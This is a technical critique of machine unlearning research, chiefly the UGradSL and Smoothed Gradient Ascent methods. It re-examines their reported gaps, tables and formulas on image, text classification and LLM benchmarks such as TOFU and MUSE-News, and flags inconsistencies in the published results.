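SalUn's gap on CIFAR-10 falls from 28.92 to 1.11 when the forget set doubles, which should not happen. The two numbers appear to come from different experiments. With a 50% forget set, the rival methods' results match those that Fan and colleagues published in 2023, and the retrained models' results match from 20% upwards. One of the 2023 tables repeats the 10% results for random labelling in its 50% column, apparently by mistake, and the same numbers appear in the UGradSL paper. Jiancheng Liu and Sijia Liu co-wrote both papers.

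On the 10% forgetting task, Di and colleagues report different results for rival methods than Fan and colleagues do, apparently because they ran the methods themselves. Di and colleagues' version of SalUn misclassified 46.95% of the forget set, compared with 2.85% in Fan and colleagues' paper. SalUn restricts random labelling to part of the network. This reduced the average gap from 7.15 to 1.15 in Fan and colleagues' experiments but raised it from 2.24 to 28.92 in the UGradSL paper.

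Poor tuning is a plausible cause. Fan and colleagues searched over learning rates and the share of parameters to freeze, whereas Di and colleagues mention searching over only SalUn's threshold.

The published gaps of 1.15 and 2.01 are not directly comparable, because each team measured against its own retrained model. Fan and colleagues' retrained model misclassified 5.24% of the forget set and had a membership inference score of 12.88%. Measured against that model, UGradSL would have a gap of 1.09 and UGradSL+ a gap of 0.96. This comparison is rough, since the original models also differed, but it suggests that all three methods perform about equally well on this task.

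### A group of people or a subclass

Di and colleagues trained a network to tell whether the person in each CelebA photograph was smiling, then removed 82 of the 8,192 people in the training data. In the second experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-20 and removed one subclass, such as one of the five kinds of fish in the "fish" class. The test set still contained that subclass.

| Method | CelebA: average gap | Minutes | CIFAR-20: average gap | Minutes |
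|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 258.69 | – | 27.35 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.79 | 25.94 | 10.21 | 7.47 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.75 | 1.20 | 42.68 | 0.11 |
| Random labelling | 5.76 | 40.09 | 28.67 | 0.37 |
| SalUn | 4.48 | 83.43 | 29.02 | 2.88 |
| UGradSL | 1.61 | 2.17 | 7.03 | 0.13 |
| UGradSL+ | 0.81 | 16.78 | 32.20 | 8.12 |

On CelebA, UGradSL+ comes closest to the retrained model, but fine-tuning and gradient ascent are also within two points of it. Deleting 82 people changes little because, for detecting smiles, a new photograph of one of them would be much like many others. The paper concludes that its method forgets identity information better than its rivals do, but the experiment does not measure this directly. Unlearning accuracy here is the share of wrong answers about smiling, and a network could give the same answers whether or not its internal features still distinguish the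 deleted people.

The retrained CIFAR-20 model misclassifies only 13.33% of the deleted subclass, because it has learned the broad class from the other four subclasses. UGradSL+ misclassifies 78.44%, so it forgets far too much. Random labelling and SalUn also forget too much. Di and colleagues reported an average gap of 2.40 for UGradSL+ on these measurements in the preprint and corrected it to 32.20 in the conference version.

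The overshoot may be partly due to the length of an epoch. The subclass has 500 images and the retained set has 49,500, so one UGradSL+ epoch goes through the forget set 99 times. Epoch length cannot be the whole explanation, because the proportions in CelebA are similar and UGradSL+ does not overshoot there.

Choosing when to stop is also harder for a subclass. For random deletion, the preprint describes choosing settings with a validation set instead of the retrained model, which is sensible when the forget set is random. But a single kind of fish is not a random sample, so ordinary validation accuracy does not show how much of it the model should forget.

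### Repeated and mislabelled results

Other baseline results also raise doubts. For removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the conference paper by Di and colleagues lists the same four measurements under random labelling in one table and under ℓ1-sparse in another. The preprint lists them under random labelling in both places, so the ℓ1-sparse label is probably the mistake. The conference paper also gives random labelling three different average gaps for this task in three tables (2.24, 2.85 and 6.76), each calculated from the same four measures.

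Two further rows appear in experiments that have little in common:

- Boundary expanding has identical results for removing an SVHN class from ResNet-18 and a CIFAR-10 class from a vision transformer, down to the standard deviations and the run time.
- Influence unlearning has identical results for removing a CIFAR-10 class from the transformer and random CIFAR-10 images from VGG-16.

In the VGG-16 experiment, the competing methods also seem to have started from different models. Test accuracy is 67.04% after fine-tuning and 94.04% after boundary expanding, and unlearning a tenth of the data could hardly cause such a large difference. The gap is 4.86 for UGradSL, 4.98 for fine-tuning and 5.13 for UGradSL+.

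The preprint includes a fairer comparison, omitted from the conference version, in which Di and colleagues tuned seven rival methods to come as close as possible to the retrained model when removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Random labelling then reached an average gap of 2.07, almost the same as UGradSL's 2.01. The table lists test accuracies between 98% and 100% for influence unlearning, fine-tuning and gradient ascent, well above their accuracies on the retained data. This is implausible for these networks, and the two columns are probably swapped in those rows. Correcting the order lowers fine-tuning's gap from 5.60 to 2.80 and influence unlearning's from 4.47 to 1.30, which would put influence unlearning ahead of both versions of UGradSL.

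### Smoothing or mixing?

Di and colleagues also varied the smoothing rate α from −0.9 to −0.1 with p fixed at 0.9, again on a random tenth of CIFAR-10. UGradSL's average gap stayed between 2.10 and 2.77, and UGradSL+'s between 1.33 and 2.97. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of α.

The sweep has no run at α = 0, so it cannot show whether smoothing helps. Its flat results also do not show that smoothing is unnecessary, because every run greatly strengthened the signal. For the memorised cat photograph discussed earlier, even α = −0.1 makes the initial push on the true class about 91 times as strong as a plain label does.

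The preprint tests smoothing separately from the mixing of ascent and descent, but at settings that Di and colleagues chose for complete forgetting. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning had an unlearning accuracy of 1.10%. Adding ascent on plain labels raised it to 14.12%, and adding negative label smoothing raised it to 25.13%. Smoothing therefore made the model forget more. But the retrained model misclassifies only 8.07% of the forget set, so on this measure smoothing moved the model farther from the retrained one. No published run uses plain labels with p and the number of epochs tuned to match the retrained model, so the experiments don't show that smoothing improves the match.

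The weight p matters more than α, at least for UGradSL+. With α at −0.4, the gap for UGradSL+ falls from 8.44 at p = 0.80 to 1.14 at p = 0.91, then rises to 2.56 at p = 0.99. The gap for UGradSL varies less, between 1.84 and 4.13. The paper's advice to keep p above 0.9 suits UGradSL+ better than UGradSL, which has its best result at p = 0.86.

### Running for too long

Di and colleagues also tracked both versions over several epochs on CIFAR-10.

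| Epoch | UGradSL: unlearning accuracy | Test accuracy | UGradSL+: unlearning accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.98% | 77.18% | 6.26% | 93.39% |
| 11 | 24.26% | 68.22% | 6.52% | 93.04% |
| 12 | 28.70% | 68.17% | 21.46% | 89.41% |
| 13 | 38.46% | 61.78% | 29.48% | 87.74% |
| 14 | 99.86% | 0.45% | 31.62% | 86.53% |

The test accuracies given here come from the column labelled "retained accuracy" in the paper, which appears to have swapped the headings for retained and test accuracy. As labelled, the preprint's version of the same table has the retrained model classifying 95.21% of its own training images correctly and 100% of the test images.

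By epoch 14, UGradSL has reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.45%, which is so far below chance that its errors must be systematic rather than random. This is consistent with a forget loss that has no lower bound. UGradSL+ is more stable, but it still ends up misclassifying nearly four times as much of the forget set as the retrained model.

The greater stability of UGradSL+ cannot come from the algorithm alone, because it minimises the same loss as UGradSL and takes nine times as many steps per epoch here. With identical settings, UGradSL+ would have collapsed during its second epoch. Di and colleagues must have used different settings, perhaps a lower learning rate or a larger p for UGradSL+, but they do not list them with these results.

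### What the membership attacks can detect

The membership inference score comes from an attack that applies one rule to every example, which Di and colleagues call a global attack. It can detect a forget set that still looks like training data on the whole, but it can miss individual examples. Suppose the retrained model would give a blurry photograph a probability of 0.2 for its true class, and the unlearned model gives it 0.7. That is a normal probability for photographs in general, so a rule shared by all examples may classify the photograph as unseen. An attack that compares the result with models trained with and without that photograph could detect the difference. The preprint lists attacks that use such comparisons, but its authors think most membership attacks take too much computation because they require training many extra models.

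The score can also contradict unlearning accuracy. When Di and colleagues removed a CIFAR-100 class by retraining only the last layers of the network, the model misclassified every image in the class, yet the attack classified all of them as training data.

An additional attack, meant to distinguish forget-set images from test images, partly addresses these limits. It is uninformative for class deletion, where it succeeds 99.23% of the time even against the retrained model, because the forgotten class is absent from the test set and the attack only has to recognise that class.

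When a random tenth of CIFAR-10 is removed, the attack should succeed close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. It succeeds 50.69% of the time against the retrained model and 55.04% against gradient ascent, which barely changed the original model. UGradSL lowers the rate to 53.54%, UGradSL+ to 52.29% and random labelling to 52.17%. UGradSL+ and random labelling therefore close almost two-thirds of the gap between gradient ascent and retraining, and UGradSL closes about a third. The attack can also reveal excessive forgetting, as with the badly tuned SalUn model, against which it succeeds 69.95% of the time.

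However, a success rate near 50% does not mean that everyone is protected. An attack that recognised one image in a hundred with certainty and guessed on the rest would be right 50.5% of the time. Di and colleagues also compare confusion matrices, which count how often a model assigns images of each class to each other class, and find no large difference between the forget set and the test set. These matrices record only the predicted class, so they would not reveal photographs that stand out because the model is unusually uncertain about them.

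## Applying the idea to language models

Di and colleagues tested UGradSL on text as well as images. They trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to sort posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset into the 20 online discussion groups they came from. They then removed one group completely.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
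| Retraining | 100% | 98.31% | 81.95% | – | 26.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.14% | 98.83% | 82.63% | 46.96 | 1.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.12% | 99.99% | 85.41% | 31.50 | 0.37 |
| Influence unlearning | 0% | 100% | 85.58% | 51.27 | 1.52 |
| Boundary shrinking | 78.33% | 97.28% | 90.93% | 9.76 | 1.42 |
| UGradSL | 100% | 96.31% | 78.54% | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| UGradSL+ | 100% | 99.76% | 84.21% | 0.93 | 2.13 |

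UGradSL took almost the same time as gradient ascent and forgot the whole group. Its gap is too close to that of UGradSL+ to rank the two, since UGradSL's test accuracy had a standard deviation of about five points. The table includes only four rival methods and omits random labelling and SCRUB, the strongest rivals on SVHN.

This is text classification. BERT reads a post here and picks one of 20 labels, and it never writes a sentence.

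### Why class smoothing does not carry over to generated text

A generative language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each choice is a classification, so a developer could smooth the labels over the vocabulary. However, the smoothed loss pushes predictions towards equal probabilities. Equal probabilities are a sensible way to express ignorance about which of 20 newsgroups a post belongs to, but over a whole vocabulary they produce random strings. A model that had never learned an author's birthplace, by contrast, would still write a grammatical sentence, perhaps with the wrong city in it. Smoothing would also disrupt the model's predictions of words such as "the" and "was", which carry no information that needs to be forgotten.

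A language model also has no fixed list of possible answers, unlike an image classifier, which has only one label that means "cat". If training makes "She was born in Kuwait City" less likely, the probability can move to "Her birthplace is Kuwait City". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence of this effect with gradient ascent and a related method, negative preference optimisation. The models stopped producing the target wording but still gave the unwanted information in other words.

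### How Smoothed Gradient Ascent works

Smoothed Gradient Ascent (SGA) uses whole answers in place of classes. Zirui Pang and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*. Their paper does not cite UGradSL, but both methods take their smoothing formula from a 2021 paper by Jiaheng Wei, Yang Liu and others. Wei also co-wrote the SGA paper, and Liu co-wrote the UGradSL paper.

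The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a question and the answer that the model should forget.
2. Collect K − 1 harmless answers, which the paper calls "normal data".
3. Compute the model's loss on the unwanted answer and on each harmless one.
4. Combine the losses, with weights set by a smoothing rate r, and update the model.

In the main test on fictional authors, the harmless answers are the most similar examples from the retained set, or "I don't know" if nothing is similar enough. The paper describes SGA as needing only forget data and generated answers, but this version also uses the retained set. In the other two tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes the replacements. For example, it turns a report of a train crash in Greece into reports of bus and ferry accidents in an invented country. The replacements for a Harry Potter passage are less thorough. Two of the three printed examples still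 mention that the Potters were wizards and that Harry survived Voldemort's attack, so training on them could replace the book's wording without removing the model's knowledge of its plot.

The smoothing rate determines how strongly the model unlearns or learns each answer. The paper gives the unwanted answer a weight of −(1 − (K − 1)r/K) and each harmless answer a weight of −r/K. A negative weight means unlearning and a positive one means learning. With three harmless answers, as in the paper's appendix, K is 4:

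| r | Weight on the unwanted answer | Weight on each harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0 (gradient ascent) | −1 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| −8 | −7 | +2 |

A negative r therefore teaches the harmless answers, and a positive r makes the model unlearn them too. The paper's third equation is hard to reconcile with this. It minimises

(1 − r + r/K) · ℓ(unwanted answer) + (r/K) · Σ ℓ(harmless answers)

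The loss on the unwanted answer already has its sign reversed, so minimising it is gradient ascent on the original loss. If the harmless losses keep their ordinary sign, a negative r makes the model unlearn the harmless answers, which is the opposite of what the weights specify. The two versions match only if the harmless losses are reversed too. The discussion of results below uses the weights in the table.

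The weights always add up to −1, so ascent outweighs learning at every smoothing rate. Like UGradSL's loss, SGA's objective has no lower bound, so SGA may slow the collapse that gradient ascent causes but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

### The formula for the best smoothing rate

Let g be the gradient of the reversed loss on the unwanted answer, so that −g is the direction of plain gradient ascent, and let h be the average gradient on the harmless answers. Pang and colleagues write the update as

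d(r) = −g + r·u, where u = h − (1 − 1/K)g

and look for the r that makes it shortest. Its squared length is

‖g‖² − 2r⟨g, u⟩ + r²‖u‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r* = ⟨g, u⟩ / ‖u‖²

The authors describe this as minimising the size of the update while ensuring forgetting, but nothing in the calculation requires forgetting. Suppose the model already predicts the harmless answers so well that h is zero. Then u is −(1 − 1/K)g, the "best" rate is −K/(K − 1), and the update is zero, so the model forgets nothing. This is a realistic risk when the harmless answers come from the retained set, because the model has already trained on them. Theorem 2 for UGradSL at least measures the distance to the retrained model, which does not appear in SGA's formula.

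The signs are also inconsistent. The gradient of the third equation has −r where the formula for d(r) has +r, so the two define opposite smoothing rates. This matters because the paper uses the theory only to predict the sign of r*. With r fixed before training, the paper estimates whether r* is positive or negative for each forget example, and reports that the predictions largely match the rates that worked best. If the experiments used the opposite convention, the same estimates would count against the theory.

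### Forgetting two fictional authors

TOFU is a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions for each. A model can't know these authors from its original training, so researchers first fine-tune it on all the answers. To get a retrained model, they repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out the forget set. Pang and colleagues removed 1% of the data, which is two authors and 40 questions. They used three models from 2022 and 2023 that are small by current standards: Llama2-7B, OPT-2.7B and Phi-1.5B.

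The main measure, *forget quality*, is a p-value. For each question, the benchmark computes the ratio of the probability the model assigns to wrong answers to the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then compares the 40 ratios from the unlearned model with the 40 from the retrained model. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. A higher value is better, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means the models are distinguishable.

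| Model | Gradient ascent | Best SGA result | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0541 | 0.4046 | 0.0971 |
| Phi-1.5B | 0.0541 | 0.0971 | 0.0541 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.0068 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 |

Pang and colleagues claim that SGA achieves the best forget quality on all three models and substantially surpasses gradient ascent. Only the OPT-2.7B result fully supports these claims. On Llama2-7B, SGA ties with gradient ascent and two other methods, and every version remains clearly distinguishable from the retrained model.

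With 40 questions, the p-value can only move in fixed steps, and the gain on Phi-1.5B is one step, the smallest possible. The test finds the point where the two sets of ratios differ most. A p-value of 0.0541 corresponds to a difference of 12 questions out of 40 at that point, and 0.0971 corresponds to 11. On OPT-2.7B, the difference falls from 12 questions to 8. A high p-value is also weak evidence that two models are alike, since a difference of more than a quarter of the questions still passes the conventional threshold.

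SGA had more chances to do well than gradient ascent because its reported results are the best from nine smoothing rates, judged on the same 40 questions. On OPT-2.7B, the best rates were −4 and −8. Compared with gradient ascent, a rate of −4 lowered the model's overall utility score slightly, from 0.4851 to 0.4747, and reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on retained questions from 0.64 to 0.59.

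The choice of harmless answers can matter more than the smoothing rate. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, forget quality rose to 0.2657 on Llama2-7B but fell to 0.0068 on Phi-1.5B. Neither source of harmless answers worked on all three models.

### Harry Potter and MUSE-News

For the copyright test, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the Harry Potter books and then tried to remove 400 passages from the first book. The *forget gap* compares how closely the output of the model and that of a retained reference model overlap with the real text. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia. Accuracy is the average over nine general tasks.

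| Model | Method | Forget gap | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | Reference model | 0 | 14.3 | 46.9% |
| | Gradient ascent | 2.73 | 1.1 × 10⁷¹ | 36.7% |
| | SGA, r = −0.2 | 0 | 6.3 × 10⁷² | 36.8% |
| | SGA, r = −2 | 0.008 | 671,000 | 45.3% |
| Llama2-7B | Reference model | 0 | 8.7 | 56.0% |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.459 | 47.3 | 50.9% |
| | SGA, r = −0.2 | 0.076 | 28.9 | 54.2% |
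| | SGA, r = −0.4 | 0.536 | 11.5 | 56.8% |

On OPT-2.7B, SGA achieves a perfect forget gap but ruins the model. Its perplexity reaches 10⁷², far higher than if it guessed blindly among all its tokens. Even at the least damaging rate, perplexity is 671,000, while every other method except gradient ascent stays below 20. The gradient ascent figures come from an earlier paper and may not be comparable with those for SGA, since it is odd for two equally broken models to have such different forget gaps.

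SGA does better on Llama2-7B. At r = −0.2 it has the smallest forget gap of any method, although its perplexity is more than three times the reference model's. At r = −0.4 its text is more fluent, but its forget gap is larger than gradient ascent's. Another method, LLMU, combines gradient ascent with training on random completions and ordinary text. It has a forget gap of 0.199 and a perplexity of 9.1, so it is probably the better compromise for anyone who still wants to use the model.

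All the positive smoothing rates tested on Llama2-7B led to perplexities above 10¹⁸. This would be expected from the table of weights, since a positive rate makes the model unlearn harmless text too.

MUSE-News tests whether Llama2-7B can forget a set of BBC articles. The retrained model scores 20.8 for reproducing their text, 33.1 for answering questions about them and 55.0 for answering questions about retained articles. SGA's best version scores 0, 0 and 1.95. The paper counts this as meeting all the criteria, because it only requires the score for retained knowledge to be above zero. That score is zero at the other eight smoothing rates.

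The benchmark also measures privacy by comparing how well a membership attack works on the unlearned and retrained models, with 0 as the ideal score. SGA's best version scores 15.57. The models at five of the other rates score within two points of 0, but they have lost all measured knowledge of the retained articles, so a useless model can get a nearly perfect privacy score.

### Changed outputs and remaining influence

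MUSE-News treats lower scores on forgotten articles as better, even when they fall below the retrained model's. As with image classifiers, a retrained model may still get some answers right, so a model that refuses every question scores lower but matches the retrained model less closely. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, criticise this scoring and consider TOFU's forget quality closer to the right test because it compares against a retrained model.

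Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. They classify gradient ascent as output suppression because it directly lowers the probability of chosen outputs without guaranteeing such a match. They count training on replacement answers as a form of editing, and training a model to answer "I don't know" as a form of refusal. SGA combines all of these. A retrained model would never have seen the replacement answers, so training on them can introduce a new difference from that model even as it removes the old answer.

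A model can also retain what it learned from an example after it can no longer repeat the example. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission. The model might later refuse every question from that collection and still be better at mathematics because it trained on the solutions. If a model retrained without them lacked the extra skill, successful unlearning would have to remove the skill too. They also cite experiments in which unlearning methods often failed to remove harmful behaviour caused by deliberately corrupted training examples. Content that seems gone in one test can reappear when the questions or the model change.

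Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals that such tests often mix. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, while "unlearning", in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set. The two goals are the same when the forget set holds every example of the concept. The newsgroup test comes close to this because Di and colleagues removed the whole class. In the Harry Potter test, however, removing the influence of 400 passages would leave whatever the model had learned about the story from reviews, summaries and the other books.

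Suppressing a private address may be enough if the only concern is that users might see it, but not if the developer has promised to remove the data's influence on the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) examines this mismatch between the reasons for unlearning and the available methods, and its consequences for copyright, privacy and safety policy.

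Retraining a large language model to check a claim of unlearning is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the unlearned model with a smaller retrained model or with a version saved before the data entered training. Researchers who use such a substitute should state what it can and cannot stand in for.
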